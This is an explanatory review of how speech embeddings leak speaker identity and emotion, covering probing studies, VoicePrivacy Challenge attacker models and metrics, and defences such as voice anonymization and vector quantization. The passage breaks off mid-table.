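# Speaker identity and emotion in speech embeddings: what leaks, and whether removing paralinguistic information prevents re-identification

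## How speech becomes an embedding, and how re-identification is measured

A speech embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes from a recording of someone talking. Much current speech software works on embeddings instead of the sound. A speech recognizer turns them into text, and a voice-login system compares two of them to decide whether the same person is speaking. Embeddings tend to contain more information than the task needs, so one computed only to transcribe a sentence may still show who said it and in what mood.

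Researchers disagree about whether that extra information can be removed. Some think a system can separate a speaker's traits from the rest of speech and replace them with another voice's, leaving emotion and intonation unchanged. Others think everything but the words must be removed. Still others think either kind of removal defeats only the attacks people have tried so far. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing what an embedding contains, what "removal" covers in practice, and how researchers score attempts to re-identify a speaker.

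### From sound wave to embedding

Most recordings in this field have a sampling rate of 16 kHz, meaning 16,000 measurements of air pressure per second. At that rate, a three-second spoken sentence becomes a row of 48,000 numbers, called the waveform. A single measurement means almost nothing, so software cuts the row into short overlapping windows, commonly 25 milliseconds long with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds, and calculates how much energy each window holds at each frequency. The results, set side by side, form a spectrogram, which is about 300 columns wide for this sentence. The software usually also merges neighbouring frequencies into a few dozen bands, spaced roughly as human hearing spaces them, and engineers call the resulting values filterbank features.

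A neural network then takes in each column together with its neighbours and puts out a new list of numbers for it, a frame embedding. In the network that Srivastava, Vauquier and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Voice Conversion-Based Privacy Protection Against Informed Attackers*, used for speaker recognition, each frame became 512 numbers. The sentence is now a table of about 300 rows and 512 columns, and a longer sentence would make a longer table. To compare recordings of different lengths, the network has to bring them to one size. It does this by pooling, which in the common x-vector design means taking the average and the standard deviation of each column over all T frames:

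μ = (1/T) Σ hₜ  σ = √[(1/T) Σ (hₜ − μ)²]

where hₜ is the embedding of frame t. That gives 1,024 numbers regardless of length, and a further layer squeezes them down to 512. Those 512 numbers are the utterance embedding. ECAPA-TDNN, a newer design, uses a weighted average and learns during training which frames deserve more weight.

Pooling explains much of what such an embedding holds. Averaging discards order, so most of the sentence's wording is lost, while whatever stays constant throughout remains. Srivastava and colleagues describe a voice-conversion method based on this idea, that speaker information is static across an utterance and content changes. An angry tone that lasts the whole sentence is also static, so averaging does not remove it.

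Speaker embeddings differ from other kinds in how they are trained. To build an x-vector model, developers train a network to identify the speaker in labelled recordings. VoxCeleb, a common training collection, has about 1.28 million utterances from 7,363 people. After training, developers remove the network's final classification layer and use the output of the layer beneath it as the embedding. Recordings of the same person have similar embeddings, even if that person was not in the training collection.

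Self-supervised speech models, such as wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, train without labels by predicting hidden stretches of audio from the surrounding sound. Information about both the speech sound and the speaker helps with the prediction, so training doesn't push the model to discard either. The model outputs one embedding every 20 milliseconds, about 150 for the three-second sentence, and developers train small models on these embeddings for specific tasks. Systems can also combine the two kinds. In the VoicePrivacy Challenge, a series of competitions, teams build systems to disguise voices and the organizers test them. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, by Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, specifies an attacker that fuses WavLM's frame embeddings with filterbank features and pools the result in an ECAPA-TDNN network.

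### Who keeps embeddings, and who keeps audio

Voice biometrics is the clearest example of storing an embedding in place of a recording. When a person enrols, the system keeps a voiceprint, which in current systems is usually a speaker embedding. An embedding of 512 numbers takes about 2 kilobytes, compared with 96 kilobytes for three seconds of uncompressed audio. Comparing embeddings also takes little computation, so an operator can search a large archive quickly. Srivastava and colleagues regarded the stored voiceprint as a greater privacy threat than the speech alone, and considered only disguise methods that don't require the user to enrol.

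A phone or smart speaker could also compute embeddings itself and send those instead of audio, so the company never holds a recording. Whether this protects anyone depends on what the embeddings reveal.

Companies have had strong reasons to gather users' speech on central servers, though. *Anonymizing Speech* (Champion, 2023), a doctoral thesis on disguising speakers, traces the practice to voice assistants, whose models improve with more data. European regulators treat speech as inherently biometric data, which puts stricter rules on storing it. Champion judges that encryption and distributed learning (training on users' devices without collecting the recordings) currently give the best privacy, but they require a company to rebuild its whole processing pipeline because the server no longer receives speech. A method that takes in speech and outputs speech works with the existing pipeline.

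That practical argument has led most research to focus on voice anonymization, which means changing a recording so that listeners and machines cannot recognize the speaker while chosen properties, such as the words, stay intact. Most large tests therefore measure how well an attacker can re-identify speakers using embeddings computed from the anonymized audio. Protection against re-identification in these tests does not carry over to embeddings computed from the original recording.

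### Words, voice and mood

The linguistic content of speech is the words. Paralinguistic information is everything else speech conveys, including emotion, pitch, rhythm and voice quality. Prosody is the part of it that consists of pitch, loudness and timing. For example, "you're leaving" can be a statement or a question, depending only on the prosody.

Paralinguistic information includes both lasting traits and temporary states, which *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (Tomashenko, Wang and colleagues, 2021) lists separately. Traits, such as accent and the sound of a particular throat and mouth, stay with the speaker from one recording to the next. States, such as anger or a heavy cold, may pass within hours. An attacker trying to link two recordings wants traits because they recur, while a call centre that analyses how its customers feel wants states. This causes problems when one acoustic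 cue serves both purposes. A person's pitch, for example, depends on both their anatomy and how excited they are.

"Discarding paralinguistic information" is therefore an imprecise phrase. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe 36 submissions to the VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge and the organizers' own baseline systems. All were built to hide the speaker while keeping the words and emotion, but they differ greatly in what they discard.

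- The lightest baseline shifts the resonances of the voice, which changes its timbre, and leaves the pitch alone.
- Another swaps the speaker embedding for an average of 100 other people's, picked at random from the 200 least similar in a pool. The original pitch curve goes through untouched.
- A third reduces the speech to a phonetic transcription and multiplies the pitch and energy of each speech sound by a random factor between 0.6 and 1.4. It keeps the original duration of every sound, so the speaker's rhythm survives.
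- A team from Johns Hopkins University transcribed the recording with the speech recognizer Whisper and had a synthetic voice read out the text. Nothing but the words gets through, minus any that Whisper got wrong.

Each system replaces the original voice with that of a pseudo-speaker, which may be artificial or borrowed. The first and last systems have little else in common, so evidence that one hides speakers' identities is not evidence that the other does.

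### What the attacker has

In July 2026, LEO Technologies began selling American prisons and jails a system that identifies who is speaking on phone calls. Prisoners place calls with a personal identification number, and they sometimes share, trade or steal these numbers. The software builds voice identities across monitored calls and alerts investigators when a voice does not seem to match the holder of the number (Biometric Update, *LEO Technologies extends prison surveillance from calls to voices, faces, and behavior*). The company says qualified staff must review a finding before anyone acts on it (Correctional News, *LEO Technologies Launches Verus Voice AI Tool to Detect PIN Abuse*, 2026).

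The product checks voices as well as numbers. The Next Web's *A new AI listens to every prison call* quotes the company's offer to let agencies upload any voice sample and search all conversations for a match. LeoTech, as the firm also calls itself, advertises identifying speakers "even when they don't want to be identified". It has not said whether it keeps the voices of the relatives and friends on the other end of the line. Kimery (2026), in *ICE seeks voice biometrics to identify detainees, outside callers*, reported that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement wants a similar system. Manríquez (2026), in *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees*, found in the agency's answers to vendors that it would build voice profiles from archived calls and had not yet set a limit on how long it would keep them.

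Callers in these systems speak in their own voices. Anonymization researchers study the same search but assume that the speaker's voice is disguised. The attacker compares recordings known to come from a certain person, called enrollment utterances, with protected recordings, called trial utterances. In the scenario of Srivastava and colleagues, someone publishes a database of supposedly anonymous speech, and an attacker who has found a sample of the target's voice elsewhere tries to pick out the target's entries. The attacker might be a hacker, an employee of the company holding the data, or someone browsing an open collection.

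How well re-identification works depends on what the attacker knows about how the voice was disguised. Researchers distinguish four levels of this knowledge. In the table, "verifier" means the speaker verification model, which decides whether two recordings come from the same person.

| Attacker | Knows | Enrollment recordings | Training speech for the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Nothing about the disguise | Original | Original |
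| Lazy-informed | The anonymization system | Anonymized with that system | Original |
| Semi-informed | The anonymization system | Anonymized with that system | Anonymized with that system |
| Fully informed | The system and the random choices behind each recording | Anonymized with the same choices | Anonymized with the same choices |

The ignorant attacker compares a natural voice with a disguised one without knowing that the second has been disguised. Srivastava and colleagues objected that earlier studies had assumed only this attacker, so the protection might depend on keeping the method secret, which security engineers have long refused to count as protection. The lazy-informed attacker runs the known recordings through the same disguise, so that both voices being compared are disguised, but does not retrain the verifier. The semi-informed attacker also disguises a large body of training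 speech and retrains the verifier on it, so that the model can learn which traces of a speaker remain. For the 2024 challenge, this meant anonymizing about 364 hours of speech from 921 people.

A fully informed attacker also knows which pseudo-speaker the system drew for each recording. Srivastava and colleagues considered this unrealistic in most cases. The exception is a system that gives everybody the same target voice, because it has no random draw to keep secret. *LiveAnon* (2026), a paper on disguising speech as it streams, uses this design and converts every utterance to a single fixed speaker.

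The organizers of the 2020 challenge tested the semi-informed attacker only after the official evaluation, but it has been the standard attacker since 2022. The 2026 version has the same name but is stronger, because it starts from a model pretrained on about 9,000 hours of voice-converted speech and then retrains it on the system under test. *LiveAnon* therefore reports its 2024-style and 2026-style results separately and warns against comparing them directly. The labels describe what an attacker knows, not how well the attacker uses it. As Srivastava and colleagues point out, many different attacks fit each label, and finding the best one is hard.

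### Scoring the attack

The verifier turns each recording into a speaker embedding and measures how alike two embeddings are. In the 2024 challenge the measure was cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. Dividing by the product of the lists' lengths makes the score depend only on direction. The pairs (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way and score 1. The pairs (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles and score 0. The same arithmetic applies to real speaker embeddings, which have hundreds of entries. If the attacker has several recordings of one person, the 2024 procedure averages their embeddings before comparing them.

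A score becomes a decision once the attacker picks a threshold θ and declares every pair above it a match. A high threshold causes misses, where two recordings of one person fail to match. A low one causes false matches between strangers. The equal error rate, or EER, is the error rate at the threshold where the two are equally frequent:

EER = P_fa(θ) = P_miss(θ)

Here P_fa is the share of different-speaker pairs that the verifier wrongly accepts, and P_miss is the share of same-speaker pairs that it wrongly rejects. A higher error rate means better privacy for the speaker. Near 0% the attacker is almost never wrong, and at about 50% the attacker does no better than guessing.

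The 2024 test set, drawn from a collection of read audiobooks called LibriSpeech, has 997 same-speaker pairs and 20,653 different-speaker pairs. Tomashenko and colleagues report an EER of 4.6% on the original, undisguised speech. At that rate, an attacker would miss about 46 of the same-speaker pairs, correctly match the other 951, and wrongly match about 950 of the different-speaker pairs. About half of all declared matches would be wrong, because different-speaker pairs outnumber same-speaker pairs by about 21 to one. This is one reason the EER alone is a poor guide to the risk a particular person runs.

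The published 4.6% is an average of 8.8% for women and 0.4% for men. These rates correspond to about 48 misses and 985 false matches among the women's pairs, and 2 misses and 38 false matches among the men's. So before any anonymization, the women in this test are considerably harder to identify than the men, who are almost perfectly identifiable.

In 2024, the two speakers in every different-speaker pair were of the same gender. The 2026 rules add pairs of one woman and one man, on the grounds that an attacker cannot tell whether the disguise has changed the speaker's gender. This change brings the number of different-speaker pairs to 40,807 and is a second reason not to compare EERs from the two years directly.

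Silence would give perfect privacy, so the challenge also scores what is left of the speech. Word error rate, or WER, covers the words. An automatic recognizer transcribes the disguised recording, and the evaluators count the errors against the true text:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the true text

If the speaker said "she left the keys on the table" and the transcript reads "she left a key on table", the transcript has two substitutions and one deletion in seven words, a word error rate (WER) of 43%. Extra words also count as errors, so the WER can exceed 100%; Srivastava and colleagues measured 115.1% for one of their conversion set-ups. The recognizer in the 2024 challenge had a WER of 1.85% on the original recordings.

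For emotion the measure is unweighted average recall, or UAR. An emotion classifier labels each disguised recording as neutral, sad, angry or happy. Recall is the share of recordings of one emotion that the classifier labels correctly, and UAR is the plain average over the N classes:

UAR = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

Averaging this way stops a common emotion from dominating the score. With four classes, a classifier that labels every recording neutral gets 100% of the neutral recordings right and none of the others, so it averages 25%, the same as chance. The 2024 classifier reached 71% on original speech, so the usable range is 25% to about 71%.

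The emotional recordings come from a different collection, IEMOCAP, in which ten actors perform conversations in pairs. The challenge therefore tests privacy on people reading books aloud and emotion on people acting out feelings. A system could pass both tests and still reveal who is speaking when the speaker is angry, because the protocol doesn't test re-identification on the angry recordings.

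## What speech embeddings reveal about identity and emotion

Researchers usually find out what an embedding contains by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts one trait from the embedding. They take recordings with known labels, such as the speaker's name or the emotion an actor is playing, and compute the embeddings without altering the model. They train the probe on most of the embeddings and test it on the rest. If the probe does much better than guessing, the embeddings carry information about the trait.

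### What a successful probe proves

A successful probe shows that someone who obtains the embeddings and enough labelled examples can read the trait with simple tools. It doesn't show that the model uses the trait, and it indicates only roughly how much information about the trait the embeddings contain. Raj, Snyder and colleagues (2019), in *Probing the Information Encoded in X-vectors*, state the usual assumption that a probe's accuracy is proportional to the information in the embedding. But Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, point out that a small probe finds only what is easy to extract, while a large one may learn so much of the task itself that its success is weak evidence about the embedding.

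When a small probe fails to identify speakers, that is little evidence that the features lack speaker information. In *SUPERB*, a set of benchmark tasks for speech models, Yang, Chi and colleagues (2021) averaged plain filterbank features over each recording and gave the result to a linear probe. The probe named the right speaker out of 1,251 less than 0.1% of the time, about the same as guessing. But a full x-vector network working from the same filterbank features told speakers apart with an EER of 9.56%, so the features did contain the information.

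Most speaker probes choose from a closed list of speakers. A probe trained on labelled recordings of 100 people, for example, picks which of those 100 is speaking in a new recording and cannot answer "none of them". Its score depends on the length of the list, since random guessing is right 20% of the time with five speakers and 0.08% with 1,251. Speaker verification, the task behind the EER, must also work for people who never appeared in training. SUPERB includes both tasks and rates verification as the harder one.

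A model that is better at identifying speakers from a closed list is not necessarily better at verifying them. In the SUPERB results, moving from the Base to the Large version of HuBERT raised closed-list accuracy from 81.4% to 90.3%, but the verification EER got slightly worse, from 5.1% to 6.0%. People show a similar split. *Evaluating Speaker Identity Coding in Self-supervised Models and Humans* (Elbanna, 2023) describes research on patients with brain damage who could still recognize familiar voices but could no longer tell unfamiliar ones apart.

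The relevant task depends on the attacker. A prison that holds a voiceprint of every inmate is choosing from a nearly closed list when it identifies which inmate is on the phone. Someone searching a leaked archive for one person needs verification, because most of the voices in it belong to strangers. A high closed-list score is good evidence that an embedding contains speaker identity, but it can't be converted into a verification error rate.

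### Self-supervised models, layer by layer

wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM share a basic design. A few convolutional layers turn the waveform into a first set of frame embeddings. A stack of Transformer layers, which let each frame draw on the rest of the recording, then revises them one layer at a time. The Base versions have 12 Transformer layers and the Large versions 24, so one recording yields 13 or 25 different sets of embeddings, and an operator could store or transmit any of them. In layer-by-layer probing, researchers average each layer's frame embeddings over the recording and train a separate probe on every layer.

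Early studies of layers focused on language. *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (Pasad, Chou and Livescu, 2021) compared the layers of wav2vec 2.0 with spectrogram features, speech sounds, words and word meanings. One of its main tools was canonical correlation, which finds the weighted combinations of two sets of numbers that correlate most strongly. The shallowest layers resembled the spectrogram. Speech sounds and then word identity became clearer in deeper layers, and word meaning peaked around layers 7 and 8 of the Base model and 14 to 16 of a Large model. After that, the embeddings became more like the input again, which makes sense for a model trained to identify a hidden stretch of sound.

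Pasad and colleagues did not test for speakers or emotions, although later papers sometimes cite them as if they had. But their ordering, with sound in shallow layers and words in deep ones, suggests that an operator might be able to protect speakers by sharing only a deep layer.

SUPERB offered a first way to check. Its probes don't use one layer. They use a weighted sum of all L layers,

h̃ₜ = Σ αₗ hₜ,ₗ  with Σ αₗ = 1

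where hₜ,ₗ is layer l's embedding of frame t, and training sets the weights αₗ together with the probe. Researchers began to read the weights as a map of where information sits. *WavLM* (2021), the paper that introduced that model, used them to conclude that the bottom layers contribute most to speaker tasks.

The layer weights turned out to be a poor guide to which layers hold speaker and emotion information. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models*, Yang, Chang and colleagues (2024) put all layers on the same numerical scale, trained probes on single layers, and compared the scores with the weights. The rank correlation was only 0.49 for speaker identification and 0.37 for emotion, where 1 would mean the same order. In the single-layer tests, the middle layers were best for identifying speakers, somewhat deeper layers for emotion, and the highest layers for speech sounds.

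Linear probes with access to all layers of the Large models identified the right speaker out of 1,251 in 86% of recordings for wav2vec 2.0, 90% for HuBERT and 95% for WavLM. They identified the right emotion out of four in 66%, 68% and 69% of recordings, respectively. In the 2021 tests, emotion accuracy with filterbank features was 35%.

Chiu and colleagues ran a larger study, with 11 models and 1,327 speakers. They trained a probe with one hidden layer of 500 units on 212,400 English recordings. For each model, they report the layer that did best on about 23,600 held-out recordings. Layer 0 in the table is the output of the convolutional layers.

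| Model | Best layer for speaker | Speaker accuracy | Best layer for emotion | Emotion accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 3 | 84.3% | 7 | 93.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 19 | 96.0% | 15 | 95.0% |
| HuBERT Base | 0 | 76.8% | 11 | 92.3% |
| HuBERT Large | 3 | 95.2% | 13 | 94.7% |
| WavLM Base | 0 | 81.8% | 7 | 91.7% |
| WavLM Large | 3 | 98.7% | 10 | 95.7% |

The speaker identification results are strong, given that guessing would score under 0.1%, but every test speaker also appeared in the training data.

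The emotion figures are much weaker evidence than they look. Five collections of emotional speech make up 16% of the data, and the rest is labeled "neutral" by default, so a probe that always predicted "neutral" would be right about 84% of the time. The emotional clips also come from different collections than most of the neutral ones, so a probe could gain accuracy by detecting recording conditions. SUPERB's 66% to 69% is better evidence because its four emotion classes are similar in size and all come from one collection, IEMOCAP.

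Sharing only a deep layer may not hide the speaker's identity, since two studies disagree about whether deep layers reveal less of it. Chiu and colleagues found that in several of the larger models, speaker accuracy dips in the middle layers and rises again towards the end. In wav2vec 2.0 Large, the best layer for identifying speakers was layer 19 of 24. Elbanna used a linear probe on 100 speakers from VoxCeleb and found that accuracy peaked at Transformer layer 4 of 24 in wav2vec 2.0 and layer 7 of 48 in a very large HuBERT, then fell. The studies used different recordings, numbers of speakers and types of probe, any of which might explain the disagreement. Someone choosing a layer for privacy can't rely on either result carrying over to a new setting.

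The layer closest to speaker-free in this literature is near the end of the Large version of Data2vec, a related self-supervised model. When Yang and colleagues probed single layers, a linear probe on this one identified the right speaker only 7.4% of the time, compared with 77% using all layers. Recognition of speech sounds from the same layer was excellent, with an error rate of 2.6%. But 7.4% is still about 90 times better than guessing, and a linear probe is the weakest attack anyone is likely to try.

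### What else a speaker embedding holds

Speaker embeddings can retain information besides who is speaking, even though training rewards them only for telling people apart. Raj and colleagues tested x-vectors for such information, using recordings of short phrases by 62 people, 49 of them men. A probe with one hidden layer recognized the speaker's sex with close to 99% accuracy when the x-vector model had been trained on noise-augmented speech. The probe could also tell almost perfectly whether the researchers had slowed a clip to half speed, sped it up by half or left it unchanged.

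More surprisingly, the probe correctly identified a clip's recording session, out of more than 800, about 45% of the time. When it was wrong, it usually chose another session by the same speaker. Pooling evidently also preserves some information about the wording. On ten phrases that all the speakers read, the probe reached an F-score of 0.80 with 512-number embeddings (the F-score combines missed and false detections).

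The session result affects how to interpret every other probe. If each speaker in a dataset used a particular microphone in a particular room, a probe can score well on speaker identification by detecting the microphone.

Luu, Renals and Bell (2022), in *Investigating the contribution of speaker attributes to speaker separability*, probed x-vectors of VoxCeleb speakers and predicted gender with 99.5% accuracy and nationality with 75.9%. Always guessing the most common class gives 70.8% and 59.6% respectively, so the x-vectors reveal gender almost completely and nationality partly. Nationality is at best a proxy for accent, which *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) measured directly. Gender was again the easiest trait to recover, followed by age, and accent was the hardest.

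Speech embeddings encode traits such as gender partly because these traits help to tell people apart. Luu and colleagues trained a model to confine gender to one dimension of the embedding. Deleting that dimension raised the model's equal error rate in speaker verification from 6.7% to 7.6%.

Speaker embeddings also carry information about emotion, which is less expected, since a person's mood changes and their identity doesn't. A steady mood survives pooling, and training on speaker labels evidently doesn't remove all of it. In *x-vectors meet emotions*, Pappagari, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that a simple linear model on features from a pretrained x-vector network was enough for good emotion recognition. They tested it on IEMOCAP, podcast speech and Crema-D, another collection of emotional speech. Raj and colleagues also cite earlier work that found both speaking style and emotion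 in x-vectors.

Newer speaker embeddings also carry information about emotion. In *What Do Self-Supervised Speech and Speaker Models Learn?*, Ashihara, Delcroix and colleagues (2024) trained an ECAPA-TDNN network on 5,994 VoxCeleb speakers and tested it on six SUPERB tasks. Although the network was trained without emotion labels, it recognized the four IEMOCAP emotions with 60.4% accuracy, compared with 29.0% for filterbank features and 69.3% for WavLM Large, the best general-purpose model in the comparison.

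Ashihara and colleagues' emotion results may not apply to stored voiceprints. Following the SUPERB method, they let the emotion classifier use all the network's internal layers, whereas a voice-login system keeps only the final embedding. Chiu and colleagues probed final embeddings from five speaker models, including two versions of ECAPA-TDNN. Emotion accuracy ranged from 89.7% to 94.4%, close to the self-supervised models, but always guessing "neutral" on this same dataset would be right about 84% of the time. The probe also classified pitch as high, normal or low with about 85% accuracy, a result that is easier to trust.

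A stored voiceprint very probably holds some information about the speaker's mood. It is much less certain how well a stranger could infer that mood from ordinary phone calls, where few people are acting.

### A gender attack on emotion models

Models built to recognize emotion can also leak traits of the speaker. *Privacy Risks in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Alsenani, Guha and Vinciarelli, 2023) considers a phone that runs the first layers of an emotion recognizer and sends their output to the cloud, where an attacker intercepts it. The recognizer was VGG16, an image-recognition network retrained on spectrograms from IEMOCAP, and it classified four emotions with 63% accuracy. The attacker inferred the speaker's gender with 51% to 95% accuracy, compared with 49% for guessing.

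Most of this wide range comes from how the researchers built the attackers. Each attacker was a gender detector trained on ordinary speech features, and it was at least 91% accurate on them. The researchers then gave it the intercepted embeddings instead. The table gives results for attackers built without knowledge of what the phone's model was for, but that knowledge made little difference overall. RAVDESS is a separate collection of acted speech by 24 people.

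| Attacker's network | Trained on IEMOCAP, like the emotion model | Trained on RAVDESS |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, the same design | 95% | 82% |
| VGG19, a close relative | 78% | 73% |
| ResNet50 | 59% | 63% |
| DenseNet121 | 53% | 51% |
| LSTM, a different family | not tested | 52% |

A detector with the same design as the emotion model can use that model's intermediate output because its own layers produce something similar. The format is new to a DenseNet, which performs barely better than chance. Alsenani and colleagues conclude that the attacker's architecture matters more than its training data, which is true of these attackers.

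The 51% figure understates the risk from an attacker who doesn't know the architecture. Anyone who can run the emotion app can record people of known gender, collect the embeddings the app sends, and train a classifier directly on them, as in ordinary probing. This removes the mismatch. For a capable attacker, 95% is the more realistic figure, at least for the early layer tested here.

Leakage fell but stayed above chance when the researchers intercepted deeper layers, and they sensibly suggest doing more of the processing on the phone. However, the attackers in this test were also detectors trained on speech, so some of the drop may only mean that deeper layers resemble the detectors' training data less. Knowing a speaker's gender roughly halves the list of candidates but doesn't identify anyone by itself.

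### Embeddings made for recognizing sounds

Some devices are designed to detect alarms, coughs or breaking glass, not speech. They often use general audio models such as CLAP, PANNs, AST and YAMNet to compute an embedding, which they may send to a server instead of the audio. If people are talking nearby, the embedding is computed from their voices too.

In *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?*, Chhaglani (2026) audited these four models with 100 two-second speech clips from five people in Mozilla's Common Voice collection. Chhaglani trained a logistic regression probe on one clip per person and tested how well it identified the speakers of 25 others. Over ten random draws, balanced accuracy, which weights each speaker equally, averaged 0.72 for CLAP, 0.52 for PANNs, 0.51 for AST and 0.43 for YAMNet, compared with 0.20 for chance.

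All four audio embeddings beat chance, even though two seconds of speech is very little to learn a voice from. Chhaglani also computed ECAPA-TDNN speaker embeddings for the same clips and measured how strongly each audio embedding correlated with them. CLAP again ranked highest and YAMNet lowest.

However, the probe only had to choose among five known speakers, so its score of 0.72 is almost no evidence of how well it could identify someone in a whole city. Common Voice volunteers also record themselves on their own equipment, so the probe may be recognizing some microphones along with the voices, as we would expect from the session result for x-vectors. The gender scores, which range from 0.73 for YAMNet to a perfect 1.00 for CLAP, have another weakness. The same five people appear in training and testing, so a probe that recognized all five voices would get every gender right without having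 learned anything about gender. Chhaglani acknowledges this and calls the study an initial audit, but it is enough to refute the assumption that an embedding is anonymous because its model was built to recognize sounds like glass and alarms.

### Hidden states of speech language models

Voice assistants increasingly run on language models that take in speech directly. Full-duplex models listen continuously, even while talking. At every moment, each layer holds an embedding of the conversation so far, called its hidden state. In *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, Kuzmin, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the hidden states of two such models, Moshi and SALM-Duplex, identify the user.

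Their test is more demanding than a closed-list probe. They trained an ECAPA-TDNN verifier on hidden states from LibriSpeech audiobook readings, then measured its EER on the recordings of the 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge. The EER was 6.4% for Moshi, compared with the 4.6% the challenge organizers had measured on the undisguised audio, so passing through a large language model hid very little of the speaker's identity.

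SALM-Duplex leaked less speaker identity, with an EER of 28.5%. This is probably because its encoder, which turns sound into input for the language model, came from a speech recognizer, where only the words matter. Moshi's encoder comes from an audio codec, which is designed to reproduce sound faithfully, and it uses vector quantization to replace each embedding with entries from fixed lists. When Kuzmin and colleagues gave SALM-Duplex a codec-style encoder, its EER fell to 11.2%, so this kind of quantization doesn't remove identity on its own.

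Speakers were harder to identify from the deeper layers of SALM-Duplex with the codec-style encoder, where the EER rose from 7.5% at the first layer to 20.1% at the last. In Moshi, the EER stayed between 5.6% and 7.3% at all the depths tested.

Kuzmin and colleagues then tried a streaming anonymizer called Stream-Voice-Anon as a defence. In one setup, it disguises the user's audio before the model receives it. In the other, it works inside the codec-style encoder of SALM-Duplex without producing disguised audio. The last column of the table is a score for the meaning of the model's text replies, where higher is better.

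| System | Defence | EER | Reply quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | None | 6.4% | 0.50 |
| Moshi | Disguised audio | 36.9% | 0.39 |
| SALM-Duplex, original encoder | None | 28.5% | 0.59 |
| SALM-Duplex, original encoder | Disguised audio | 34.6% | 0.55 |
| SALM-Duplex, codec-style encoder | None | 11.2% | 0.45 |
| SALM-Duplex, codec-style encoder | Disguise inside the encoder | 41.0% | 0.39 |

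The headline result is a rise in equal error rate (EER) from 11.2% to 41.0%, where a higher EER means speakers are harder to re-identify. The 11.2% comes from the researchers' own version of SALM-Duplex, which leaks far more than the original. Measured against the original, the defence raises the EER from 28.5% to 41.0% and lowers reply quality from 0.59 to 0.39. Disguising the audio and keeping the original encoder protects speakers less, but it also lowers reply quality much less.

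The 41.0% also depends on a fairly weak attacker. Kuzmin and colleagues used a lazy-informed attacker, whose verifier never trains on disguised speech, and they say better attackers would probably find more. Longer conversations also help the attacker. They tracked a privacy score that runs from 0, when an attacker can reliably link a user's recordings, to 1, when linking is impossible. Over ten turns of dialogue, the score fell from 0.90 to 0.78 for the best-protected system and from 0.83 to 0.67 for protected Moshi.

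*Sensitive Speaker Attribute Leakage in Speech–LLM Pipelines* (Sepanta and Brutti, 2026) examines how demographic traits and emotion leak as speech passes through the stages of a system that couples a speech model to a language model. Sepanta and Brutti trained one classifier with a separate output for each trait, applied it at different stages, and tried masking chosen traits. Both the leakage and the success of the masking varied with the stage and the trait, so a developer who checks one stage for one trait learns little about the others. For example, a system that hides a user's age at one stage may still expose their mood at the next.

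## The case for separating speaker identity and removing it

The leaks described so far come mostly from models that were not designed to hide information. A model trained to separate speaker identity from other information might leak much less. One hint of this is that SALM-Duplex leaked less with its speech-recognizer encoder than with a codec-style one.

The argument for separation builds on the idea behind pooling, that a speaker's identity stays fixed throughout an utterance while the words change. Matassoni, Fong and Brutti (2024), in *Speaker Anonymization*, also count prosody among the parts that change. If this is right, a system can put the fixed part in one vector and the changing parts elsewhere, then replace that vector with another person's.

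As a practical case for removing speaker identity, Tomashenko and colleagues describe a call centre that uses an outside firm's speech analytics. The firm needs to know when a customer is angry without knowing who the customer is. They consider preserving emotion generally compatible with European data protection law, as long as nobody can link the emotion back to the person and it reveals no sensitive health information.

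### Quantization as a filter

A frame embedding describes both a speech sound and one person's way of producing it. Vector quantization tries to keep only the sound. The model has a fixed list of K vectors, the codebook, and replaces each frame embedding h with the nearest entry:

q(h) = eₖ, where k = argminᵢ ‖h − eᵢ‖²

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the codebook held (1, 2) and (3, 1). One speaker's "ah" comes out as (1.1, 2.0) and another's as (0.8, 2.3). Their squared distances are 0.01 and 0.13 to (1, 2), and 4.61 and 6.53 to (3, 1). Both frames are closer to (1, 2), so both become (1, 2), and the difference between the speakers disappears. But if the codebook also has an entry at (0.8, 2.4), the second speaker's frame becomes (0.8, 2.4) instead, and an attacker can tell the two apart again.

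A codebook whose entries correspond to speech sounds can remove much of the speaker's identity, while a larger one with enough entries to also distinguish individual voices may remove very little. That would explain how Moshi's codec could quantize speech and still reveal who is speaking.

In *Paralinguistic Privacy Protection at the Edge*, Aloufi, Haddadi and Boyle (2020) designed EDGY, a filter of this kind, to run on a phone or smart speaker. The device quantizes the frame embeddings and sends only the result to the cloud, so the study is one of the few that test protected embeddings instead of disguised audio.

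They tried three versions, two of which use CPC, a self-supervised model that learns to pick the true upcoming frames from a set of decoys. One builds its codebook by k-means clustering after training, and the other learns it during training. The third version is an autoencoder, which learns to rebuild the sound from the quantized frames. The learned codebooks have 512 entries, so each frame carries at most 9 bits.

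Aloufi and colleagues report that speaker identification accuracy fell by 14–38% and emotion recognition accuracy by 34–59% when classifiers used quantized features instead of TRILL, an embedding designed to capture the non-verbal side of speech. The underlying accuracies show that these are percentage points. Classifiers picked the right speaker out of 1,251 in 42% to 49% of recordings with TRILL, compared with 12% to 28% with quantized features. The smallest drop in speaker identification, from 41.7% to 27.9%, is 14 points, or 33% in relative terms. The largest drop in emotion recognition, from 70.0% to 11.7% on a collection with only four speakers, is 58 points, or 83% in relative terms.

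TRILL is a different model, so neither range isolates the effect of quantization. Comparing the same model's features before and after quantization is fairer. The last column of the table gives the error rate in a test of whether two examples of the same speech sound lie closer together than examples of different sounds. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model and codebook | Speaker accuracy before | Speaker accuracy after | Speech-sound error after |
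|---|---|---|---|
| CPC, k-means | 44% | 17% | 10% |
| CPC, learned | 44% | 24% | 51% |
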